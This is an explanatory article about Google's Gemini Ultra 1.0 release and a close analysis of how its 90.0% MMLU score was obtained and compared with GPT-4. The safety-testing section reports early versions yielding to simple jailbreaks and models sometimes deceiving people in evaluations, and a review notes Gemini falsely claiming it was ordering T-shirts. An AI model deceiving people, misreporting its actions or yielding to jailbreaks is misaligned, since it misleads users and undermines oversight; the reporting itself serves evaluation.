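# Gemini Ultra 1.0: Google's February 2024 release and the claim of human-expert performance on MMLU

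## What did Google release in February 2024, and why did Ultra come later than the other Gemini models?

Gemini Ultra 1.0 is a large language model that Google announced on 6 December 2023 and released to the public on 8 February 2024. It was the largest of the three sizes in Google's first generation of Gemini models, above Gemini Pro and Gemini Nano. People could use it through Gemini Advanced, a paid version of the chatbot that Google had until then called Bard. In December, Google said that Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and was the first AI model to outperform human experts on it. Google replaced Ultra in the chatbot within months.

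A large language model is a program that responds to a prompt one word at a time, choosing among the words that are likely to come next. Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback* calls it a "prediction engine". Developers train such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model processes a very large amount of material and learns patterns that help it predict the next word. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* gives the example of "peanut butter and", after which a trained model rates "jelly" as more likely than "shoelace".

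Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers first train it on selected examples of good responses. People then compare alternative responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most of the training that makes a model follow safety rules also happens in post-training.

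A chatbot is an interface to a model of this kind, with other software around it. Google said in July 2024 that its chatbot's model drafts several responses, sometimes using a web search, and that the system then discards drafts that fail a safety check and ranks the rest. The model can be changed without replacing the chatbot, and Google did this twice in Bard's first year.

### Bard and the race with ChatGPT

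After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "Code Red" and warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of Google's search business (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). On 6 February 2023 Pichai presented Bard, which Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, called Google's answer to ChatGPT. Bard was at first open only to selected testers.

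Bard started on a small version of LaMDA, a model that Google had built for conversation. Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, wrote that Google chose the smaller model because it needed much less computing power, which let the company serve more people and collect more feedback. In March 2023 Google opened sign-ups in the United States and Britain. It labelled Bard an experiment and included one of the chatbot's mistakes, a wrong scientific name for a houseplant, in the launch post. Hsiao (2023), in *What's ahead for Bard*, reported that Google ended the waiting list on 10 May and opened Bard in more countries, including India. Google also moved Bard to PaLM 2 that month, which its *Bard's latest update* describes as a far more capable model.

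Pichai was already talking about Gemini in public that May. The wait for it then became a news story of its own.

### The reported delays and the December announcement

In mid-November 2023, Jon Victor reported in The Information, a technology news site, that Google had told some cloud customers and business partners to expect Gemini by November but had recently moved the date to the first quarter of 2024. He cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge. Choy (2023) repeated the story on 17 November in *Google Delays Release of Gemini AI to 1Q 2024*, and reported that a Google spokesperson declined to comment on "rumors or speculation".

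A second report, by Victor and Amir Efrati in The Information, was out by 3 December, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly postpones launch of next-gen chatbot Gemini until early next year* (2023). They wrote that Pichai had scrapped a series of launch events in California, New York and Washington, and that Google had put off Gemini's public debut to January. One of their unnamed sources said this was because Google had found that the AI did not reliably handle some questions in languages other than English. On 4 December the reporters added that Google now planned a virtual preview, possibly that week, and that Google representatives had told cloud customers they would not get the "primary version" of Gemini until 2024.

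The preview came two days later. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, announced all three sizes at once (Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory) but released only two of them:

- Nano, the smallest, runs on the device itself. It went into Google's Pixel 8 Pro phone, where it summarised recordings and suggested replies to messages.
- Pro, the middle size, replaced PaLM 2 in Bard the same day, in English, in more than 170 countries and territories. Developers could use it from 13 December.
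- Ultra had no public release yet. Google promised it to developers and business customers "early next year", along with a new version of the chatbot under the name Bard Advanced.

Pichai and Hassabis said Google was holding Ultra back because it was still completing "extensive trust and safety checks", including red-teaming by outside parties, who attack the model on purpose to find out how it fails. Google was also still refining the model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the meantime, selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts would get early access. Fortune (2023) reported that even Bard Advanced would at first go only to a test audience.

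Pichai and Hassabis did not mention trouble with other languages. The reported reason and the stated one are compatible, though, since a model that handles non-English questions badly needs more post-training. Ultra's paid release in February was in English only, but this is weak evidence for the reported reason, because Google had also brought Pro to Bard in English first, and The Information's source was talking about Gemini and its launch events, not about Ultra in particular. Google's own account has better support. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the models, which it updated for the February release, describes red-teaming and outside tests on a version of Ultra from December 2023, so at least some of the promised checks used the model as it stood around the time of the announcement. The public record doesn't show whether Google would have released Ultra sooner had it been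 stronger in other languages.

### The release of 8 February 2024

Bard Advanced was released under a different name. On 8 February, Hsiao (2024) announced in *Bard becomes Gemini* that Bard would now be called Gemini and its paid version Gemini Advanced. From then on, "Gemini" could mean a family of models, a chatbot or a phone app, and most people who tried "Gemini" in February 2024 had not tried Ultra.

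The free chatbot continued to use Pro 1.0, which Google offered in over 40 languages and more than 230 countries and territories. Ultra 1.0 came only with Gemini Advanced, which was available in English in more than 150 countries and territories. Gemini Advanced was part of a new subscription, the Google One AI Premium Plan, which cost $19.99 a month after a two-month free trial and included two terabytes of online storage. Google said subscribers would also "soon" get Gemini in Gmail, Docs, Slides and Sheets. It had been selling its AI features in those apps as Duet AI, a name it now dropped.

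Both free and paying users could use the phone apps. On Android, Google released a separate Gemini app, which could also replace Google Assistant, the company's older voice assistant, when a user held the power button or said "Hey Google". On iPhones, Google added Gemini to the existing Google app. Both launched in the United States in English, and Google planned to expand to more places and add Japanese and Korean starting the following week.

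Hsiao said that raters in blind tests preferred Gemini Advanced to the leading alternatives. The technical report gives more exact figures for the gap between the paid and free versions, from a test that Google designed and ran itself. Raters used difficult prompts containing anywhere from one instruction to dozens, and checked each instruction separately. Gemini Advanced followed 87.4% of the instructions, and the free chatbot with Pro followed 77.8%. Gemini Advanced followed every instruction in the prompt in 54.1% of its responses, compared with 38.5% for the free version.

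Developers had to wait longer for Ultra. Google's updated report still described it as a future release on the company's programming interface (API), which lets other companies build a model into their own software.

### What Google disclosed about the model

Ultra is a Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. Google trained it on text, images, audio and video together instead of joining separate models afterwards. The training data included web documents, books and code. Ultra's context, the material it can process at once, holds up to 32,768 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, so this is about 25,000 English words by the usual rule of thumb. To test whether Ultra could use its whole context, Google's researchers placed pairs of keys and values at the start, added long filler text, and then asked for the value paired with a particular key. Ultra retrieved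 the right value 98% of the time.

*Gemini* reports that Google trained Ultra on its own TPUv4 chips, which it groups into "SuperPods" of 4,096, and linked SuperPods in several datacentres into a single training run. The chips within a SuperPod divided the model among themselves, and different SuperPods processed different portions of the data. At that scale, some hardware is always failing. The older remedy is to save the model to storage at intervals and return to the last saved copy after a failure. Google said this would have wasted too much time, so it kept copies of the model's state in the memory of running machines and restarted from an intact one. By its figures, the share of time spent on useful new computation in its largest training job rose from 85% to 97%. More rarely, chips silently produced wrong results. Google expected this to affect training every week or two, and its engineers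 caught the errors by replaying computations that should have given identical results.

Google did not disclose Ultra's scale. The report's summary sheet for Ultra lists both computing requirements and model statistics as "Not reported". Google gave the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) for the two versions of Nano, 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion, but not for Pro or Ultra. It described "a large fleet" of chips without saying how many, and named the method it used to choose the amount of training data without giving the amount. Outside readers therefore cannot tell from the report how large Ultra was, what it cost to train, or how much of its performance came from its size.

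Google disclosed that it made two post-trained versions of each model, one for its chatbot and one for developers. Gemini Advanced subscribers used the chatbot version, with safety filters and other software around it. Several of the tests below used the developer version.

### Testing before release

To test Gemini Advanced itself, Google recruited 164 employees from 65 offices in 24 countries as red-team testers, who submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations. Larger safety evaluations produced over 100,000 ratings across all of the company's content policies. Google also opened the product to its staff, and tens of thousands tried it in the first 14 hours. From outside the company, 120 invited users and another 50 experienced ones gave feedback, and a group of security testers tried to break the product's protections.

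Google tested the developers' version with harsher attacks. Its red team imitated attackers with different levels of skill, from someone with a few hours and no technical training to someone able to retrain the model. Early versions were vulnerable to simple jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and complied with requests that promoted violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. Google said it mitigated this in later versions, but testers still found weaknesses across its content policies with mild attacks, and more with strong ones.

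Independent groups also had access to the December 2023 version for some weeks. They chose their own methods and wrote their own reports, but they could only send the model prompts and read its responses, and they did most of the testing with safety filters on. Google listed the subjects they covered but not what they found, so readers have little basis for judging how useful the testing was.

Google published more about its tests for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable harm on a large scale. The results were mostly reassuring:

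- In cybersecurity, Ultra solved various entry-level hacking exercises but struggled where it had to explore and plan over many steps. Its accuracy at spotting security flaws in code was notably low.
- In conversations with human participants, Pro and Ultra sometimes managed to deceive or influence people. Overall the results were mixed.
- Agents built on the two models did not come close to succeeding at most tasks that involved acquiring resources or improving themselves.
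- Without hints, the models generally failed to notice opportunities to modify the computer systems they were running on.
- On biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, experts judged responses to 50 adversarial questions in each field, and on chemical hazards Google used over 360 questions with fixed answers. It concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

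These are prose summaries with almost no scores, and Google left the details for a later paper. They are still consistent with a model that was good at answering questions but poor at carrying out long tasks on its own.

The first public failure after the release was in image generation. On 22 February 2024, Google paused the chatbot's generation of images of people after it had produced historically inaccurate ones, such as German soldiers of the Second World War shown as people of colour. Imagen 2, a separate image generator, made those images, not Ultra.

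## How did Ultra reach 90.0% on MMLU?

Google got the 90.0% by using a new method to answer MMLU, a test from 2020. Ultra answered each question up to 33 times, 32 of them with written reasoning, and a fixed rule then decided which answer counted. Ultra scored 84.0% with one direct answer per question, so the reasoning and the rule added six points.

### The test

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) because existing language tests were becoming too easy for models. Models had passed human performance on the GLUE test within a year of its release in 2018, and they matched it on GLUE's harder successor about as fast. Those tests mostly measured skill with language, and Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure how much of the specialised knowledge in its training text a model could use.

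Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The 57 subjects include law, history, physics, marketing and philosophy. Some appear at several levels. For instance, mathematics has elementary, high school and college sections, and psychology has high school and professional ones.

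Every question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while the three smaller versions did no better than guessing. GPT-3's scores varied widely by subject, from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. It did better in college medicine (47.4%) than in elementary mathematics (29.9%). Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 had learned facts more readily than procedures.

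One of the high school mathematics questions reads: "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The answer is B, because the list includes both 25 and 100. Anyone who just subtracts 25 from 100 gets 75, which is option A. Many other MMLU questions only require recalling a fact, such as when in pregnancy morning sickness is typically a problem.

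### Direct answers, written reasoning and votes

Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU for direct answers. Their prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved questions from it, and ends with the new question and the word "Answer:". The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it assigns the highest probability as its next token. Giving five solved questions is called five-shot prompting. The examples show the model how to respond but don't change the model itself, and they are the same for every test question in a subject.

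In Google's report, a greedy answer is the model's most probable answer, given without written reasoning before it. Ultra scored 84.0% with greedy answers in the appendix and 83.7% with five-shot prompting in the main results table. Google did not explain the difference.

A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. For the list question, it might write that 100 minus 25 is 75, that the count must include both ends, and that the answer is therefore 76. This helps because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, which limits how much of a calculation it can do if it has to answer at once. Writing the steps down lets it use each result in the next step.

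The benefit of written reasoning depends heavily on the kind of question. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared direct answers with written reasoning on three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Reasoning raised their scores by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, but by only 2.4 to 4.6 points on 800 MMLU questions.

A single chain can go wrong at any step. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method of sampling several chains and taking the most common final answer. The model picks each next word at random, favoring likelier words, so each run can produce a different chain. If the mistakes are random, they scatter over the wrong options, while the correct chains all reach the same answer. Voting beat a single chain on all four models in that paper, including GPT-3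 and Google's LaMDA.

Voting can lower accuracy if the mistakes are not random. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a vote over three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4% on questions about videos, compared with 78.5% for a single ordinary run, because at least two of the runs often shared the same misreading.

### Uncertainty-routed chain of thought

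Google's new method starts with a vote but doesn't always accept the result. *Gemini* describes a procedure that comes to four steps:

1. Sample 32 chains of thought for the question.
2. Count how many of them end in each option.
3. If the most common option has a large enough share of the 32, give that option as the answer.
4. If it does not, set the chains aside and give the greedy answer.

The method therefore uses disagreement among the chains as a sign that the model is uncertain. The share needed in step 3 is the threshold. Suppose it is 60%, so that at least 20 of the 32 chains must agree, and take two invented questions:

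| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chains ending in A, B, C, D | 4, 22, 5, 1 | 11, 5, 9, 7 |
| Most common answer | B, with 22 of 32 (69%) | A, with 11 of 32 (34%) |
| Greedy answer | C | D |
| Final answer | B | D |

On the first question, the vote passes the threshold, so the greedy answer has no effect. On the second, a plain vote would have given A, but only 34% of the chains ended in A. That is below the threshold, so the final answer is the greedy one, D.

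The 60% threshold is only an example. Google chose a threshold for each model by testing on MMLU's validation set, 1,540 questions that Hendrycks and colleagues had kept apart from the roughly 14,000 test questions for such tuning. This was a legitimate use of the set, and because Google tuned only one number, there was little room to fit the validation questions by luck. However, *Gemini* does not give the threshold for any model, the prompt for the chains, or how random the sampling was, so outsiders could not have repeated the procedure exactly even with full access to Ultra.

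At a threshold of zero, the method always accepts the result of the vote, and at a threshold above 100% it always gives the greedy answer. The best threshold on the validation set therefore does at least as well there as voting alone or greedy answers alone. It could do slightly worse on the test set, but a large loss would be surprising.

In the main results table, Google labelled the score "CoT@32" and explained the fallback in a footnote. A reader who missed the footnote could easily take the label to mean a plain vote over 32 chains, a different method that gave Ultra a much lower score. Google used eight chains instead of 32 for Gemini Pro, which scored 79.1%, up from 71.8% with five-shot prompting.

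### How much routing added

The appendix compares three methods on Ultra and on OpenAI's GPT-4, which Google tested through OpenAI's API:

| | Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Vote over 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Uncertainty-routed, 32 chains | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 gained about three points from voting and nothing more from routing. Ultra gained only one point from voting, then five from routing.

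Google did not publish Ultra's individual answers, but these figures imply that the greedy answer and the majority answer (the most common one among the chains) were sometimes right on different questions. Routing picks one of the two, so for it to reach 90.0%, both can be wrong on at most 10.0% of the questions. The greedy answer is right on 84.0%, so the majority answer alone must be right on at least 6%. The majority answer is right on 85.0%, so the greedy answer alone must be right on at least 5%.

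So on at least 11% of the questions, either the greedy answer or the majority answer was right, but not both. If it was exactly 11%, the threshold must have selected the right answer every time. If only the greedy answer was right on 8% of questions and only the majority answer on 9%, the threshold had to select the right answer for 82% of those questions (14 of 17 percentage points).

Routing differs from voting only on questions where the vote falls short of the threshold, so the whole five-point gain over voting came from those questions. On them, the greedy answers got about 700 more questions right than the majority answers did, or 5% of the test. The six-point gain over greedy answers came entirely from questions where the chains agreed enough to meet the threshold.

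Google did not report how often Ultra used its greedy answer instead of the majority vote. If it did so on a fifth of the test, the greedy answers to those questions were 25 percentage points more accurate than the vote. If it did so on a tenth, they were 50 points more accurate. Either way, Ultra did far better without written reasoning on the questions where its chains of thought disagreed.

### Why would the direct answer be better?

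Google's untested intuition was that chains of thought might do worse than the greedy answer when the model is "demonstrably inconsistent". Ultra's scores fit this, but it doesn't explain why ignoring the chains in those cases helped Ultra so much and GPT-4 not at all.

Part of the reason may be MMLU's mix of questions. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that written reasoning helps mainly on mathematics and symbolic problems. According to Kurtulush, 95% of the total MMLU gain the paper measured came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. On a question about a single fact, a chain of thought adds little and creates more chances for error.

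Microsoft used a similar idea on GPT-4 within a week of Google's announcement. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* describes a method that combines reasoned and direct answers, and calls Google's method "related". According to the documentation, *promptbase*, the researchers wondered whether elaborate reasoning did less well on very simple questions. They added ten prompts that asked for an answer directly, and first had GPT-4 judge whether each question needed a scratch pad. If it did, the reasoned answers counted double in the final vote; if not, they counted half. This added about half a point on MMLU and brought GPT-4 to 90.10%. Microsoft combined the two kinds of answer differently from Google and had already improved the reasoning prompts, so this did not repeat Google's experiment. Still, the result suggests that direct answers helped GPT-4, though the gain was only about a tenth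 of what Ultra gained from routing.

Other models also get some questions right only without reasoning. In Kurtulush's test, this happened on 3.4% to 7.6% of the MMLU questions, depending on the model, while 5.8% to 10.5% were right only with reasoning. Ultra's minimums of 5% and 6% are therefore not unusual in themselves. The comparison is rough because Kurtulush used the first 800 questions in order, which probably cover only a few subjects, and ran one chain per question. A vote across several chains would have removed some of the accidental errors.

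Knowing which answer to trust is harder. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, studied the reverse arrangement, in which a model answers directly first and reasons only if its confidence is low. Across seven tests, including a corrected version of MMLU, a perfect router would have been 4% to 5% more accurate than reasoning every time. At their best, the four real confidence measures mostly matched the accuracy of constant reasoning while reasoning less often, and none worked well on every model.

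Ultra's five-point gain over voting is thus about as large as a perfect router's gain in that study. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test agreement among many chains, which may be a better signal than the ones they used. But no threshold is likely to be perfect, so Ultra's two kinds of answer probably differed in correctness on well over 11% of the questions.

A more mundane possibility is that many of Ultra's chains of thought trailed off or ended in an unclear answer. A chain of thought is free text, and a program has to find the final letter in it. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent evaluation, counted the answer as C whenever its program could not find one. Google did not describe how it handled such cases. Unclear answers would have lowered both the agreement among the chains and the accuracy of the vote, and switching to the greedy answer would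 have corrected the results on those questions. That would produce the pattern in Google's figures, but nothing Google published confirms it or rules it out.

### What the score measured

The 90.0% score probably belongs to Ultra before post-training. The results table in *Gemini* marks some scores, such as those for writing code, as coming from a post-trained model, but not the MMLU score. The December 2023 version of *Gemini* does the same with a different abbreviation. Google did not state outright which version of Ultra it tested, but Gemini Advanced ran on a post-trained one, and the report gives no separate MMLU score for it.

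Google also does not say in the report that Gemini Advanced answered users by this method. That would have been expensive, since the model would have had to write 32 responses to every question. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* left out repeated sampling for this reason. The method also needs answers that a program can count, such as four lettered options, whereas 32 draft emails would rarely match. Google's chatbot did draft several responses, but it ranked them instead of taking a vote on the answer.

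Google's announcement described the method more loosely. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that it let Gemini "think more carefully before answering difficult questions" and that this improved on "just using its first impression". The BBC's *Google claims new Gemini AI 'thinks more carefully'* reported this as a claim about the model's general abilities, although Google was describing its approach to one benchmark. The description fits only the questions on which the chains agreed. When they disagreed, as they probably did on many of the hardest questions, the method discarded the reasoning and used the model's immediate answer.

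## Was Ultra better than GPT-4?

Ultra and GPT-4 were about equally good. Ultra scored higher on most of the tests in Google's report, often by a small margin. On MMLU, which model scored higher depended on the prompting method. People who tried both chatbots in February 2024 disagreed about which one was better.

### The comparison Google promoted

On its promotional page for Gemini, Google compared Ultra's 90.0% on MMLU with GPT-4's 86.4%, but the two scores came from different methods. Ultra's score used CoT@32, the vote over 32 chains of thought that falls back on a direct answer. GPT-4's was the five-shot score that OpenAI had published. Google noted in small print that evaluations of the earlier leading models "use different prompting techniques".

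The technical report, *Gemini*, has figures for both models under each method:

| Method | Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| CoT@32 | 90.04% | 87.29% |
| Five-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Google measured GPT-4's 87.29% itself in November 2023, through OpenAI's API, so when it announced Ultra it already had a GPT-4 score from the same method as Ultra's. Using that score would have cut Ultra's lead from 3.6 points to about 2.8, still a clear lead on a test of some 14,000 questions. Google's bigger omission was GPT-4's 2.7-point lead under MMLU's usual method.

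The Decoder, a technology news site, soon pointed out that Ultra beat GPT-4 with only one of the two methods, and wrote that the real news was how narrowly Gemini won overall. In *Gemini vs. GPT4*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, patrickvonplaten listed four tests on which the two models had used comparable prompts. Ultra was slightly ahead on two and clearly behind on the other two, including MMLU, and he concluded that it was "not really" better. One reply noted that OpenAI, like Google, had reported its own model's scores.

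In Google's defence, the report printed both comparisons in the same table, and Ultra beat GPT-4 when both models used the more elaborate method, CoT@32. Google's rule for GPT-4's scores on the promotional page was also to use OpenAI's published number where one existed and run its own test only where none did. But Google had designed CoT@32, and Ultra did not lead under any other method in the report. The method suited Ultra unusually well, though it did not obviously handicap GPT-4, since Google chose the threshold separately for each model.

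### Why developers' scores are hard to compare

A gap of two or three points means less when different companies have run the tests. In May 2024, two Stanford researchers, Mai and Liang, published their own MMLU scores for 25 models in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. HELM is Stanford's open-source system for testing language models. Mai and Liang used the same five examples in each subject for every model, kept the prompts the same except where a model could not work with them, and released all the prompts and responses.

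Mai and Liang wrote that Google's comparison of Ultra with GPT-4 "was not a controlled comparison". They also complained that developers often published too little about their prompts for anyone to repeat a test, and that some, including OpenAI in its GPT-4 paper, had tested internal versions of their models that outsiders could not use.

In their own test, GPT-4 scored 82.4%, four points below OpenAI's figure. They used the June 2023 version, so some of the difference could come from changes to the model. All eight models available only through a company's service scored lower than the developer had reported, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. Of the 17 downloadable models, all but one scored within two points of the reported figure. This suggests that the missing details and private versions mattered, although closed models also tended to be harder to prompt in the standard way.

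The 25 models included Gemini Pro but not Ultra. Pro's five-shot scores give an idea of the uncertainty. Google reported 71.8%, Mai and Liang got 70.0%, and *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* had put it at 65.22%. That spread of more than six points is over twice the gap between Ultra and GPT-4 under either method. GPT-4's five-shot lead is therefore weak evidence that it was the better model at direct answers. On Google's own measurements of greedy answers, the two were level.

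### Microsoft's answer

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, responded on 12 December 2023, six days after Google's announcement. It reported that with better prompting, GPT-4 could reach 90.10% on MMLU, just above Ultra's 90.04%.

Its researchers started from Medprompt, a method they had developed for medical exam questions. *promptbase* describes three parts:

1. For each test question, a program finds the training questions closest to it in meaning and uses those as the solved examples, instead of a fixed set for the whole subject.
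2. GPT-4 writes the chains of thought for the examples, so no human expert has to.
3. GPT-4 answers the question several times, with the four options in a different order each time, and the most consistent answer wins. Shuffling the options reduces the effect of any preference for, say, whichever one comes first.

Medprompt brought GPT-4 to 89.1% with five runs per question and to 89.56% with twenty. Medprompt+, which adds direct answers to the vote, contributed the last half point. Microsoft's chart lists 31 runs for this final version, so it needed about as many as CoT@32.

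The winning margin of 0.06 points is about eight questions out of 14,000, far too few to rank the models. Microsoft had also done what Google's critics complained of. It compared its own model, using a method built for that model, with a rival using a different method. Outsiders couldn't try Medprompt+ on Ultra, which had no public release yet, and they couldn't fully repeat it on GPT-4 either, because it relied on confidence scores that OpenAI's public API did not then provide. The result does show that GPT-4 could score higher than the 87.29% in Google's report.

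It may not have been the same GPT-4, however. Microsoft used GPT-4-1106, a version OpenAI had released in November 2023. Google said only that it tested GPT-4 through the API that month, without naming a version. This matters more for Microsoft's other results, some of which differ sharply from Google's:

| Test | Ultra | GPT-4 in Google's report | GPT-4 in Microsoft's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 53.2% | 52.9% | 68.4% |
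| HumanEval (writing Python code) | 74.4% | 67.0% | 87.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.4% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (multi-step reasoning) | 83.6% | 83.1% | 89.0% |

On MATH, Google showed both models four solved problems first, while Microsoft showed GPT-4 none, which is called zero-shot prompting. GPT-4's extra 15.5 points could come from the newer version, from the freedom to set out its work in its own way, or from both. Ultra might also have gained from zero-shot prompting, so Microsoft's 68.4% result doesn't show how far ahead GPT-4 would have been under equal conditions.

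The HumanEval comparison is fairer because the scores all came from zero-shot prompts, but Google used the GPT-4 figure that OpenAI published at the model's release in March 2023. By December, customers could use a GPT-4 that was much better at writing code. Google's report contains a hint of this. Google tested GPT-4 through the API on Natural2Code, a set of coding problems it wrote itself so that they wouldn't be on the web, and got 73.9%, only one point behind Ultra. Ultra's seven-point lead on HumanEval probably came mostly from comparing it with an older version of GPT-4.

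Ultra's GSM8K score came from a vote over 32 reasoning chains, and GPT-4 beat it without any examples in its prompt. The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks* called Google's original message "somewhat misleading", judged the two models to be on par, and said both companies were using these small differences mainly for publicity.

### "30 of 32" benchmarks

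Google also said that Ultra had set new records on 30 of 32 benchmarks. Many readers took this as a score against GPT-4, but the tables in *Gemini* support a smaller number:

| Kind of test | Records, by Google's count | Of these, wins over a GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 of 12 | 9 |
| Images | 9 of 9 | 8 |
| Video | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Speech | 5 of 5 | 0 |

In the video tests, Google compared Ultra with older and more specialised systems, such as DeepMind's Flamingo, and for one of the six tests the report lists no competing system. Google had not yet tested Ultra on audio, so it counted speech records set by Gemini Pro, which beat OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper and an earlier Google system.

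That leaves Ultra with 17 wins over GPT-4 or GPT-4V, the version that accepts images. Seven of them were by 1.5 points or less, including MATH (0.3 points) and BIG-Bench Hard (0.5). Google also tested both models on 150 recent questions from American mathematics competitions, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. Ultra solved 32% and GPT-4 30%, a difference of three questions.

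Ultra's results on images were stronger. It beat GPT-4V by 5.2 points on questions about infographics, by 4.3 on reading text in photographs and by 3.1 on mathematics with diagrams. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, Google advertised a lead of more than five points, but it was again comparing a vote over 32 Ultra responses with a single GPT-4V response. With one response each, the lead was 2.6 points, and GPT-4V did better in science and business.

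GPT-4 beat Ultra on only one test in these tables, HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. GPT-4 scored 95.3% and Ultra 87.8%. Google argued that training data can easily influence scores on this test. After a hundred extra training steps on web text related to HellaSwag's training questions, Ultra scored 96.0% with one example in the prompt, compared with 92.3% for GPT-4. So a small amount of related text can more than make up a gap of this size. Google had no way of knowing whether GPT-4 had learned from such text, and the same doubt applies to the tests that Ultra won.

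### The demonstration video

The best-known dispute of the launch was about a video that appeared to show Gemini talking with a person in real time about drawings and objects on a table. Google had made it by giving the model still images and written prompts, then shortening the responses and waiting times. Google disclosed the shortening in the video's description, but many viewers felt deceived. The video didn't compare Gemini with GPT-4, but Google lost some trust over it, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Good Is Google Gemini Advanced?* listed the "heavily edited" demo among the possible reasons for Ultra's hostile reception two months later.

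### Reviews and user preference

Google claimed that blind raters preferred Gemini Advanced to its rivals, but Hsiao did not give the margin, the number of raters or the names of the other chatbots. Google's report does give figures for an instruction-following test, but Google ran it only on its own models, so it doesn't show how they compare with GPT-4. The share of single instructions followed rose from 59.5% with PaLM 2 to 87.4% with Gemini Advanced.

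The most careful independent review came from Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who had used Gemini Advanced for over a month before its release and said he took no money from AI companies. In One Useful Thing's *Google's Gemini Advanced*, he called it "clearly a GPT-4 class model" that did not obviously beat GPT-4. He found GPT-4 much more sophisticated in its use of code and better at some hard verbal tasks, such as writing a sestina, a strict verse form. Gemini was better at explaining things and at working with images and search. But it spoiled his tutoring prompts by giving students too much help when they were supposed to struggle with a concept themselves. It also repeatedly told him it was ordering him T-shirts, which it could not do. Mollick planned to keep using both. His review, which he described as "tasting notes", contains examples instead of scores.

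First impressions on social media were much worse. The Algorithmic Bridge reviewed them on release day and concluded that people were "extremely disappointed". Users posted trick questions that Gemini Advanced got wrong and ChatGPT got right, including one about the weight of feathers and lead. Such posts are poor evidence, because people with no complaints rarely post and OpenAI had had many months to correct its model's mistakes on popular trick questions. But they do fit Mollick's finding that GPT-4 was stronger on some puzzles.

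Journalists were divided too. Tom's Guide's *I just tested Google Gemini Advanced*, written after a day of use, called it a real alternative to the paid version of ChatGPT. SFist's *The Reviews Are Rolling In for Google's New Chatbot Gemini* (2024) found that reporters "weren't overly impressed". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The One and a Half Gemini* (2024), preferred Gemini Advanced to GPT-4 for most text queries, but much preferred OpenAI's image generator.

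A large blind vote would have been better evidence than any of these. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare two anonymous responses to their own prompt and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by the results. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT finally has competition* reported that Bard entered the ranking in second place in January 2024, but Bard was then running a version of Gemini Pro. Ultra had no Arena score when Google released it, and there seems to be no public ranking of it from the following months. Limited access may be the reason, since in mid-February Google (2024) was still giving Ultra's API to "select developers and partners".

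### Gemini 1.5 Pro and Ultra's replacement

Google announced Ultra's successor, the mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 15 February 2024, one week after releasing Ultra. In *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis said that it achieved "comparable quality to 1.0 Ultra, while using less compute", but they did not say how much less. The saving came partly from a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model consists of many smaller networks and uses only the relevant ones for a given input.

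Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.0 Pro on 87% of the benchmarks Google used in development and performed at a "broadly similar level" to Ultra. Its standard context was 128,000 tokens, four times Ultra's. Some developers and business customers could try it with a million tokens, enough for an hour of video or 700,000 words. Mowshowitz called it "truly bizarre" to start charging for Gemini Advanced and then announce a week later that a cheaper class of model was about as good.

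Google first released Gemini 1.5 Pro in a limited preview for developers and businesses. Gemini Advanced subscribers got it in May 2024, after about three months with Ultra. That month Google also introduced 1.5 Flash, an even lighter model for fast, high-volume work, in *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context*.

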